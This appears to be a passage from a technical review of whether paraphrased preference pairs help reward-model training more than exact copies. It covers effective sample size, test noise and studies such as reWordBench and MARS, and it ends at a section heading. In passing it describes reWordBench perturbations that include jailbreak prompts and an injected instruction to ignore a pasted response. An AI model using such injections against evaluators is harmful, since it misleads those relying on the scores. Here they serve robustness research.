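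The formula is common in fields where measurements come in clusters. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* (Sikkel, Francis and colleagues, 2017) applies it to heart cells, since cells from one rat tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 cells taken from ten animals, twenty from each, give about as much information as 19 independent cells. In the paper's own data, allowing for clustering changed one difference between failing and healthy hearts from statistically significant (P = 0.018) to not significant (P = 0.109).

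Developers can easily make the same mistake when testing a reward model. Accuracy is an average, so the formula applies to it exactly if the examples have equal variance and any two versions of the same pair have the same correlation. If a developer tests on 200 pairs in four versions each and r is 0.8, the 800 results are about as informative as 235 independent ones. Error bars calculated as if all 800 were independent will be much too narrow.

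The formula is only a rough guide for training, because a reward model learns many things at once and no single value of r fits all of them. In the two-feature example, the original pair and its style-swapped version have the same content difference, so the correlation for content is 1. For style it is −1, so the style contributions of the two versions cancel out. Mistakes in the labels have a correlation of 1 however much the wording varies, because every version reuses the same annotator's decision. Four versions each of 1,000 pairs might therefore count as far more than 1,000 pairs for learning to ignore bullets, but still only 1,000 for averaging out misclicks.

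### How rewriting goes wrong

Some rewrites lose the fact that the label depends on. Wang and colleagues note that older methods that delete words at random can remove a "not". Language models rarely make that kind of error, but they can still change an essential detail while rewording a response. Razin and colleagues found one invalid paraphrase by hand, and it had this problem. The prompt had a single correct answer, such as the name of a particular country. Their instructions to GPT-4.1 contained the response without the prompt, so nothing in them showed that the exact answer mattered. Including the prompt might have prevented the error. It is safer to instruct the rewriter to keep names, numbers, quotations and code unchanged.

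Style rewrites can also remove substance. *DynaCF* lists removing unsupported claims about a program's efficiency among its changes to the text around code. If the rejected response was worse because it made such a claim, the rewrite removes that flaw.

Rewriting can also remove the difference in quality that the label was based on. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses state the same facts, but the chosen one is clear and the rejected one is clumsy. A language model that rewrites both will probably make both clear. Each rewrite keeps its meaning and would pass a check like the one Razin and colleagues used, but the label no longer reflects a difference in quality. If a small difference remains, the training loss pushes the reward model to exaggerate it. In the two-feature model, a content weight of 2 gives a margin of 2 on a pair that differs only in content, by 1. If rewriting shrinks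 that difference to 0.2, the same margin requires a weight of 10.

Smoothing may explain part of the fall in accuracy from 75.2% to 68.7% in Razin and colleagues' test. If each of the nine flagged paraphrases had spoiled a different pair and left the reward models guessing on it, accuracy would have fallen by only about one point. The rest of the fall could come from the reward models' reliance on familiar wording, as the researchers argue, or from paraphrases that made good and bad responses more alike. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they checked only whether each response had kept its meaning.

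Style-swapped rewrites can end up with wrong labels, because people sometimes prefer a response for its style. If two responses have nearly equal content and the annotator chose the one with bullets because it was easier to follow, swapping the styles makes the label wrong. Swaps are safest when one response is clearly right and the other clearly wrong.

Finally, rewriting can add surface cues. In experiments by Radliński and colleagues, the GPT models' paraphrases were on average 1.24 to 1.41 times as long as the originals. If a developer paraphrases only the chosen responses, extra length will predict the label in the added pairs, and so will the words and sentence patterns the rewriter uses most. These traces can be easier to detect than quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that a decoder, which is a separate network from the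 reward model, could tell chosen responses from rewritten ones with up to 87.7% accuracy but did little better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

Rewriting both responses in every pair gives both sides the rewriter's style, so its effect mostly cancels. The developer can also rewrite only the chosen response in one copy of each pair and only the rejected response in another. If the rewriter's style is the second feature, the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in these two copies are roughly (1, 1) and (1, −1), as with the original pair and its style-swapped version, so training does not push the reward model to favour or avoid that style.

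## Have duplicated and rewritten data been compared directly?

Based on searches as of October 2026, no reward-model study appears to have compared rewritten pairs with exact copies. The searches did not cover judge models separately, so such a study may exist for them. Researchers have run parts of the experiment in DPO, in text classification and in the training of language models on ordinary text.

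### The missing experiment

Suppose a developer has 4,000 labelled preference pairs from one source and picks 1,000 at random as the original data. The developer then trains reward models on four training sets, which are the arms of the experiment. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Arm | Training set | Examples | Test accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 76.0% |
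| Copies | Four copies of each pair | 4,000 | 77.5% |
| Rewrites | Each pair and three rewrites of it | 4,000 | 78.7% |
| New pairs | All 4,000 different pairs | 4,000 | 81.0% |

Training on the copies gained 1.5 points over training on the original data, which is the effect of volume. The rewrites gained another 1.2 points over the copies because their wording was more varied. New pairs gained a further 2.3 points over the rewrites because they added what rewriting couldn't, namely other prompts, other responses and 3,000 more judgements. A paper that compared only the rewrites with the original data would report a gain of 2.7 points, although copying alone would have produced more than half of it.

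Each arm makes one pass over its training set, so the original arm gets a quarter as many updates as the others. With as many updates, it would be almost identical to the duplicated arm, and there would be no volume effect to measure. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) applies the same logic to language-model training. It compares a run on repeated text both with one pass over the same text and with an equally long run on entirely fresh text.

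The paper turns the first comparison into an exchange rate. If U is the number of different tokens (words or pieces of words), D the total number including repeats, and U_eq the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass, the value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

The value of repeats can be measured as the number of new pairs that would raise accuracy by the same amount, divided by the number of repeats added. This rate is 1 if repeats are as good as new pairs and 0 if they add nothing. In the invented experiment, if 1,500 different pairs were enough to reach 77.5%, the 3,000 added copies were worth 500 new pairs, a rate of 0.17. If 2,100 different pairs were enough to reach 78.7%, the rate for rewrites would be 0.37. A developer choosing between a rewriter and more annotation would find these rates more useful than accuracy points, but would have to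 train on several amounts of new data to calculate them.

The developer should also tune each arm equally, trying the same learning rates, choosing among them on the same validation pairs, and ending the learning-rate schedule at that arm's last update. Extra passes can help at one learning rate and hurt at another, so a rate chosen for the rewrites could make the copies look useless.

The stopping point can matter even more. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained small language models for 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, either repeating the text exactly or replacing some tokens at random. With the smaller model, the lowest validation loss was 4.97 for exact repeats and 4.84 for replacement, a gap of 0.13. After 32 passes the gap was 1.38, because the loss on exact repeats had climbed to 7.80. The benefit of replacement therefore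 looks about ten times as large at the end of training as it does when each run is measured at its best. These figures come from a single seed, but any alternative will look better than it should when compared with copies that were trained on for too long. The random tokens also added no useful meaning, so some of the benefit of varied data may come simply from making the text harder to memorise.

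If the developer filters the rewrites, each pair must have as many copies as it has remaining rewrites. A pair with only one of its three rewrites left should appear twice in the copy arm. Otherwise, the two arms would weight the same pairs differently, and the gap between their results would partly reflect that weighting.

Even a well-matched comparison of rewrites with copies measures only the net effect of rewriting. If varied wording raised accuracy by two points and labels made invalid by rewriting lowered it by two, the comparison would show no difference even though wording mattered.

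### Could the differences be noise?

The invented differences are small enough that chance could produce them. If a reward model gets a proportion p of n independent test pairs right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 2,985 pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,985) = 0.0073, or about 0.7 points. A score of 80.0% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 78.6% to 81.4%. If the developer tested two models on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, and a lead of 1.2 points would be weak evidence that one model is more accurate.

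Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the copy-trained and rewrite-trained models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, or about 298. With a lead of 1.2 points, the rewrite-trained model would be right on 167 of those and the copy-trained model on 131. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, so the lead would be of borderline statistical significance. Halving the standard error would require four times as many test pairs.

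A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs caused by the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged their text classification results over ten seeds. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, their paraphrases raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 56.1%. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 points without the paraphrases and 2.7 with them. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a researcher who ran each version once would see the paraphrases do worse about one time in four.

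In the four-arm experiment, the developer should also vary which 1,000 pairs serve as the original data. Otherwise, one unrepresentative sample could skew the results for every seed.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives for reward models, has a test set that would suit the experiment well. Its final evaluation excluded 2,245 of 24,806 pairs (about 9%) because their prompts also occurred in the training, validation or earlier test data. This left 22,561 pairs from 12,554 prompts. If the pairs were independent, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 0.27 points. Pairs with the same prompt probably aren't independent, but counting each prompt as one observation raises the standard error to only about 0.36 points. A test of that size could detect the invented 1.2-point wording effect if the developer ran enough seeds.

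### What reward-model studies compare instead

Most augmentation studies compare an enlarged dataset with the original. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) trains reward models on real pairs, synthetic pairs and a mixture of both, and reports that mixing generally helps. Its main comparison does not include a run on real pairs duplicated to match the size of the mixture. The same is true of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which also uses a baseline reward model to select the more informative synthetic examples, so any gain could come from that selection as well as from volume or variety.

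Tao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for synthetic pairs, and exact copies are a useful test of it. They create new pairs by adding noise to a compressed form of each response's embedding and decoding the result. One of their theorems limits how much this can shrink the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, as scored by the best possible reward model. When the noise and decoding error are small, the margin can shrink only slightly. Both are zero for an exact copy, so it preserves the margin perfectly.

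Tao and colleagues' other main theorem states that, under certain conditions, a large enough augmented set reduces the reward model's error. They attribute this to an effective increase in sample size. But exact copies can't reduce the error in this way, because they don't change which model minimises the average loss. Any reduction must come from variation among the synthetic pairs, so an added pair needs more than a preserved label to be informative.

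### Half the data at the same size

The closest thing to a control for dataset size in preference training comes from a study of DPO, *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024. Its method starts with preference pairs in which a judge has also scored each response, and makes two pairs from each one. Suppose the chosen response scored 9 out of 10 and the rejected one 8. In one new pair, the instructions specify a score of 9, and the label stays the same. In the other, they specify a score of 8, and the label is reversed, so the response that scored 8 is now preferred. When the trained model is used, the instructions specify a score of 10.

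The augmentation doubles the dataset, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that augmented only the first half of UltraFeedback and left out the rest. That training set had as many examples as the original but only half its prompts and responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Training data | Size | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.93 | 49.20 |
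| Original data | 1× | 21.46 | 50.70 |
| Half the data, augmented | 1× | 29.56 | 53.12 |
| All the data, augmented | 2× | 31.17 | 59.27 |

Half the data, augmented back to the original size, gave better results than the full original set with both models. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto, which has harder prompts, by 5.0 points with Qwen and 5.5 with Gemma. Extra volume can't explain these gains, because the two sets were the same size.

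Zhang and colleagues call the half-data results comparable to those from the full augmented set. That description is fair for Qwen, which kept 83% of the full set's gain in AlpacaEval win rate over ordinary DPO, but Gemma kept only 28%. The full set has more examples and more prompts than the half set, so the rest of Gemma's gain could come from either.

The instructions also account for some of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues gave the ordinary DPO version of Qwen the same request for a score of 10, its win rate rose from 21.46 to 24.44. The version trained on augmented data reached 29.56, so the augmentation itself also helped.

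Still, this is weak evidence about paraphrasing. The experiment trains a language model with DPO, and its augmentation conditions on scores without changing the wording of the responses. The scores also add information that a paraphrase would not, since they can show that the rejected response was nearly as good.

The same control would be harder for paraphrases to pass. The developer would compare 500 pairs in two wordings each with 1,000 different pairs, which tests whether a paraphrase is more useful than a new pair. Beating the new pairs would be impressive, but paraphrases that fell short might still be much better than copies.

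Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a comparison with duplicated data. It used SPPO, a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already been trained on UltraFeedback. A further round of DPO on the same data lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate from 55.60 to 52.75, while a round on the augmented version of the data raised it to 60.97. However, the augmented round used twice as many examples and again benefited from the scores.

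### Copies and paraphrases in text classification

Radliński and colleagues did include exact copies in an emotion-classification study that comes close to the four-arm design. In a set of Reddit comments, they enlarged the five rarest classes, which had 75 to 291 examples each, and then trained two classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The table gives F1 scores for those five classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed examples and false alarms.

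| Enlargement of the rare classes | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Exact copies, five of each example | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4, one at a time | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| Back-translations by DeepL | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, shown five samples | 0.326 | 0.309 |

Copies did about as well as the new examples and GPT-4's paraphrases. Averaged over the two classifiers, five of the study's six sets of paraphrases scored below the fivefold copies. DeepL's back-translations were clearly better than copies, but copying alone achieved 70% of their improvement with LaBSE and 62% with DistilBERT. Without the copies for comparison, all of that improvement would have seemed to come from rewriting.

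Copying gave the rare classes more weight in the loss, which is a standard remedy for imbalanced classes. This probably gave it an advantage that it wouldn't have if a developer copied every pair in a preference dataset equally. The copied and translated training sets may also have differed in size, since DeepL translated the comments through ten languages and the copied set had five of each example. Radliński and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their results are erratic. Going from three copies to five raised DistilBERT's score from 0.229 to 0.307 but left LaBSE's almost unchanged.

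Two baselines in Wang and colleagues' main comparison add near-copies of the original texts, with either simulated typing errors or errors typical of scanning software. The comparison has no exact copies. The near-copies contain almost no useful new wording, yet those with typing errors improved classification by an average of 5.40% and those with scanning errors by 4.73%, compared with 5.64% for ChatGPT's paraphrases. On MNLI, where the classifier chooses one of three possible relations between two sentences, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 53.9% with scanning errors and to 53.8% with ChatGPT's paraphrases.

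Random guessing on MNLI would score about 33%, so the classifier had learned little from the original data, and training on it for longer might have helped as much as either kind of augmentation. The errors could also have made the texts harder to memorise, as the random tokens did in the Korean experiment. Most of the benefit of ordinary paraphrasing in this study didn't depend on good paraphrases. Wang and colleagues' method gained nearly twice as much as ChatGPT's paraphrases, but part of that may come from how it selects examples.

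### Repeated and rephrased text in language-model training

Direct comparisons are easier to find in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes a test in which the team trained an early version of its model on Wikipedia text in three ways, then measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

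| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

Rephrasing gained 5.18 points in total, but 3.63 of those came from replacing the original text with a single rephrased version, which the model trained on ten times, with no variety between passes. Perhaps the rephrased text stated the facts more plainly, or in a form closer to the questions. Using ten different versions instead of repeating one added only the remaining 1.55 points, and the team reports one figure per method, with no error bars.

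The basic four-arm design would not show whether rewrites beat copies because they are more varied or because the rewriter writes better training text. A fifth arm, with one rewrite of each pair copied four times, would separate the two explanations. The Kimi Team rephrased each large collection at most twice.

An older experiment that prompted much of the interest in rephrasing showed a far larger effect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote short biographies with six facts about each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They pretrained a small language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether it could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half.

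| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, facts in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with the facts shuffled | 96.6% |

Every run had 80,000 training steps, so the comparison between repetition and variety is fair. With one biography per person, each biography appeared about 540 times in training, and with five versions, each version appeared about 108 times. Shuffling the sentences, which adds no new words, helped more than rewording them while keeping their order.

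To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on single biographies, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had memorised the biography as a sequence, so its recall of the employer depended on the birth date, university and other details that came first, which a question giving only the person's name doesn't supply. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

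The size of the effect depends on the training procedure. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Mixing in the questions trained the model to store facts in a form it could use to answer them. Rewriting was crucial only when pretraining included no examples of how the model would have to use the facts.

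### Why preferences may be different

A reward model doesn't usually have to recall a particular training pair, whereas a language model trained on biographies must learn each person's facts separately. Knowing Anya's employer doesn't help it predict Carlos's, and varied wording helps it attach each fact to the right name. A preference for accurate cooking times can appear in hundreds of pairs about eggs, rice and roast chicken. Those pairs already vary in wording, and the reward model can learn what they have in common, so rewriting one of them should add less than rewriting the only biography of Anya.

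*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which compared repeated text with the same amount of different text, gives some indirect support for this. Repeated mathematical text was a good substitute for new mathematical text. With Wikipedia text, two passes did only slightly worse than new text, but heavier repetition did much worse. One plausible explanation is that mathematical documents share methods, while encyclopedia articles mostly contain separate facts. If preferences are more like methods, copies will compare better with rewrites in reward modelling than they did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. However, the paper didn't test preferences, and repeated text still did worse than new text in both domains.

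Allen-Zhu and Li also trained their models from scratch on a narrow set of biographies, whereas developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned many ways to say the same thing. That is probably why Razin and colleagues' ordinary reward models performed so well on paraphrases of short responses. Training and use are also more alike for a reward model, which scores responses in both, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to turn memorised biographies into answers.

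Memorisation is the goal when a language model learns someone's birth date, and the only danger is that the model stores the date in a form it cannot use. A reward model, however, can get worse by memorising one annotator's doubtful choice between two responses. Rewriting might make that choice harder to memorise word for word, but it could also teach the reward model to apply the mistake more widely.

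Finally, a preference label can depend on wording, so a rewrite that keeps every fact can still make the label wrong. Biographies don't have this problem, because a fact such as a birth date stays true in any wording.

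## What happened when paraphrases were added to reward-model training?

In the fullest test so far, Wu and colleagues found that adding paraphrases made reward models more consistent but not always more accurate. They built reWordBench to measure how small changes to a text affect a reward model, then trained three reward models to see whether paraphrases would help.

### What reWordBench changes

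reWordBench takes comparisons from RewardBench and alters them in 28 ways that should leave the better response better. The table gives examples of each kind.

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; a random Twitter handle at the end; the chosen response pasted into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it; the prompt in a letter-shift cipher |
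| Imitations of everyday noise | A paraphrase; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; typing errors; look-alike letters from other alphabets; one deleted word |
| Changes for one subject | Python code with shortened variable names; the comment "# bad" after each line of code; swapped answer formats in maths; jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules |

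Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, three of them generative, on comparisons changed in 28 ways. All ten lost accuracy, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The score-producing model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost its lead on 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's maths comparisons, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected response always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could use this surface cue to get every comparison right without checking any arithmetic. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so the model had presumably learned something about mathematics too, but it had relied partly on the format.

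Some of the changes test more than robustness. A reward model that fails on a prompt in cipher may just be bad at ciphers. Deleting a random word can change the meaning, and the similarity check Wu and colleagues applied to these deletions might not catch it. One of the code changes puts "# bad" after each line of the chosen program and "# good" after each line of the rejected one, which arguably makes the chosen program worse and the rejected one better. No reward model should be expected to score 100%, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models that face the same changes.

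### Three ways to train on the same ratings

Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer2, in which each response has ratings on five scales. The models learned to predict these ratings rather than to rank pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. At test time, the score is a weighted sum of the five predictions.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, paraphrased every response. The researchers told it to maintain the style and keep the meaning completely the same, but didn't show it the prompt that each response answered. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which gave worse results in early trials.

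With a single rating s for simplicity, let r be the reward model's prediction for the original response and r′ its prediction for the paraphrase. The three models minimised the averages of these losses:

standard training: (r − s)²

paraphrases as extra data: (r − s)² + (r′ − s)²

consistency penalty: (r − s)² + α(r − r′)²

The extra-data model learns to predict the same rating for both versions. The penalised model learns to predict the rating of the original and to score the paraphrase like the original. Wu and colleagues set α, the weight on this second objective, to 10. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model ranked correctly before and after the reWordBench changes.

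| Category | Original: standard | Original: extra data | Original: penalty | Altered: standard | Altered: extra data | Altered: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
| Simple average | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.6 |

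Using paraphrases as extra data raised average accuracy on the altered comparisons by less than half a point and lowered it on the originals by about 2.5 points. The penalty raised accuracy on the altered comparisons by 2.2 points and lowered it on the originals by 3.7. On Safety, both methods lowered accuracy on both the altered and the original comparisons.

The paper reports one score per model and category, without error bars. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, an average of about 750 per category. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for a category of that size is about 1.5 points. The extra-data model's half-point gain on Chat Hard is therefore negligible, but its loss of 4.8 points on the original Safety comparisons is harder to attribute to chance.

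Wu and colleagues mainly measure robustness by the drop in accuracy between original and altered comparisons. Both uses of paraphrases reduced this drop in every category, but a model can reduce its drop by doing worse on the originals. On Chat Hard, the penalty cut the drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reduction of roughly half. More than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original comparisons. On Safety, the extra-data model had a smaller drop than the standard model (7.2 points compared with 9.2), even though it ranked fewer altered comparisons correctly.

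The researchers argue that high accuracy on the original benchmark can be a sign of overfitting, so accuracy on the altered comparisons is a better guide to quality. The maths answer formats show that this concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on the altered Safety comparisons also fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety suffered because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. They acknowledge that it has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, yet accuracy on the altered Reasoning comparisons rose.

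### Did the models get better at paraphrases?

The paper also reports the drop in accuracy caused by paraphrasing alone. Subtracting this drop from the original accuracy gives the approximate accuracy on paraphrased comparisons, assuming the paraphrase test covered nearly all the comparisons in each category.

| Category | Standard | Extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
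| Chat Hard | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Safety | 72.8 | 77.4 | 75.0 |

On Safety, training on paraphrases helped, and extra data worked better than the penalty. On Chat, the differences were small. On Chat Hard, where the rejected response is often subtly wrong, the standard model did best even on paraphrased text, even though the other two models had trained on paraphrases from the same language model, with the same instructions, as those in the test.

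One possible reason is that paraphrasing removed the subtle differences between responses that decide hard comparisons. Both models would then learn to give those differences less weight. The effect would be stronger in the penalised model, because its training penalises any difference between the scores of an original and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale, so their results don't establish how often this happened.

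The benefits extended to changes the models had not seen in training. On changes other than paraphrasing, the average drop on Chat was 15.9 points with standard training, 12.7 with extra data and 8.3 with the penalty. The training paraphrases contained no deliberate typing errors or rows of quotation marks, so the models probably became less dependent on exact wording in general. This is a reason to test an augmented reward model on more than the output of the rewriter used for its training data.

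### Extra data already contains a weak penalty

The extra-data and penalised models used the same paraphrases, so the gap between them comes from how the paraphrases entered the loss. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that the two losses are closely related.

Let a = r − s be the error on the original response and b = r′ − s the error on its paraphrase. The extra-data loss can then be split in two:

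a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2

The term (a + b)²/2 is twice the squared error of the average of the two scores. The rating cancels in a − b, leaving r − r′, so (a − b)²/2 is a consistency penalty with a weight of ½. Adding paraphrases as ordinary examples therefore already encourages the model to score both versions alike. An exact copy always gets the same score as the original, so the penalty is zero and the total is 2a², twice the standard loss.

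The built-in penalty is weak. Its weight is ½ and the accuracy term's is 2, a ratio of 1 to 4. In the penalised loss the ratio is 10 to 1, so consistency counts about 40 times as much relative to accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy term alongside the built-in penalty uses the average of the two scores, while the one in the penalised loss uses only the original's score.

Suppose a response has a rating of 3.

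| Score of original | Score of paraphrase | Extra-data loss | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 6.56 |

With extra data, the loss is the same whether the model's scores are consistently 0.4 too high or vary between 0.4 too high and 0.4 too low. The penalty makes the loss for the inconsistent scores 41 times as large as for the consistent ones.

A reward model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the consistency penalty but be useless. The accuracy term prevents this, but a strong penalty still pushes the model to ignore anything that paraphrasing tends to change, and some of those things may affect quality. This could be why the penalised model had the lowest accuracy on the original comparisons in every category.

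The Bradley–Terry loss contains a similar penalty, but on margins. If the original pair has a margin of m₁, the paraphrased pair a margin of m₂, and their average is m, then for margins that are fairly close together the combined loss is approximately

−2 log σ(m) + σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) × (m₁ − m₂)²/4

The weight on the squared difference, σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/4, falls from 0.063 at an average margin m of 0 to 0.026 at 2 and 0.002 at 5. Once the model ranks both versions confidently, the loss therefore barely penalizes a difference between their margins. The loss also depends only on margins, so a developer who wants the scores themselves to match would need a separate penalty.

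### Was it the wording or the extra training?

Without a run that used exact copies, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the paraphrases' wording from the effect of their number. How much this matters depends on how the paraphrases were added to training.

The extra-data loss puts a response and its paraphrase in a single example. If training followed the formula literally, the extra-data model made as many updates as the standard model. Replacing the paraphrase with an exact copy would then only double the loss on every example, and a common optimiser such as Adam largely cancels out a constant factor. The missing exact-copy model would be almost identical to the standard model, so the differences in the table would come from the paraphrases themselves.

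If the paraphrases were separate examples instead, the extra-data model received twice as many updates as the standard model. Its training would be comparable to four passes over the original ratings rather than the standard model's two, and overfitting could explain some of its loss of accuracy. The reported training details, two epochs and a batch size of 128 for every model, fit both readings.

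The penalised model offers firmer evidence. Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that accuracy dropped less under stronger penalties when the prompt contained the chosen response and an instruction to ignore it. A larger dataset can't explain this trend, because the set of paraphrases stayed the same as the penalty increased. But the trend doesn't show that simply adding paraphrases to the data works better than adding copies, because copies can't produce a consistency penalty.

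*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* tests the effect of volume more directly by training its separate decoder network on 20,000 examples, 80,000 examples, and 20,000 examples augmented with rewrites in varied styles. Adding the rewrites helped more than increasing the amount of data. This suggests that varied style can help more than volume for some tasks, but the decoder is not a reward model. Because it has to recognise content behind different styles, it should benefit from style rewrites more than most networks would.

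### Did the chosen responses improve?

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the penalised reward model led to better text. They used best-of-64 sampling on prompts from RewardBench and UltraFeedback. They also fine-tuned the language model on the best-of-64 responses to the UltraFeedback prompts, then had it write one response to each RewardBench prompt.

With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, responses obtained with the penalised reward model beat those obtained with the standard one in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. Using either reward model to select responses or train the language model produced responses that beat the unaided model's in about 60% to 80% of comparisons.

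Language models often favour longer responses when they act as judges, so the researchers repeated the test on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. With best-of-64, the penalised model won 58% of these comparisons on RewardBench prompts and 57% on UltraFeedback prompts. After fine-tuning, it won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, which gives a standard error of three to five points. The best-of-64 results suggest an advantage that doesn't depend on length, but the fine-tuning result is consistent with no advantage.

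The same Llama model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the final responses. Training a reward model to score Llama's wording as highly as the original wording could make it more likely to select responses that Llama rates highly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might have given a more complete evaluation. A judge from another family of language models would also have helped rule out this explanation for the results.

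The results support the consistency penalty. But the comparison doesn't include the extra-data model, so it doesn't show whether simply adding paraphrases to the training set would lead to better text.

### Paraphrasing the uncertain pairs

Wu and colleagues paraphrased every response once. *MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) proposes generating more paraphrases for pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain. Its reward models are trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the method can use the margin between the two responses' rewards as a measure of uncertainty.

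Before each round of training, the current reward model calculates the margin mᵢ on every pair i. The pair's share of the paraphrases is

qᵢ = exp(−τ|mᵢ|) / (exp(−τ|m₁|) + … + exp(−τ|m_N|))

where N is the number of pairs and τ controls how strongly the method favours margins near zero. With a budget of B paraphrases, pair i receives B × qᵢ of them, divided between its chosen and rejected responses. Every version of the chosen response then forms a pair with every version of the rejected one. A single paraphrase on each side turns one pair into four, and two on each side turn it into nine.

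The main experiments used 1,000 training pairs, a budget of 2,000 paraphrases per round and a small reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness from which the researchers took the helpful part, and from UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared four approaches:

- no augmentation
- uniform augmentation, with the same paraphrase budget for every pair
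- West-of-N, an earlier method that generates several new responses and makes a pair from the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest
- MARS

On all three datasets, training without augmentation improved on the untrained starting model, whose accuracy was close to chance. Uniform augmentation raised accuracy slightly further, and MARS had the highest accuracy. The paper shows these accuracies in a chart but doesn't list the values.

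The researchers then used the reward models to train two small language models with a PPO-style method and had another language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compare the results. The table gives MARS's share of wins, as reported in the first version of the paper.

| Language model | Preference data | MARS against West-of-N | MARS against uniform augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 52% | 51% |
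| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54% | 58% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 54% | 52% |

MARS won all six comparisons with uniform augmentation, but five of the six win rates were between 51% and 53%. A 51% win rate is two standard errors above an even split only if it comes from about 10,000 independent judgments. The six wins are also weaker evidence than they appear if each dataset's reward models served both language models, because there would then be only three independent comparisons, and MARS would win all three by chance one time in eight.

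The table doesn't include a language model trained without augmentation, so it can't show whether paraphrasing improved the final text. It shows only that distributing the paraphrases differently may have helped slightly.

### Were the training sets the same size?

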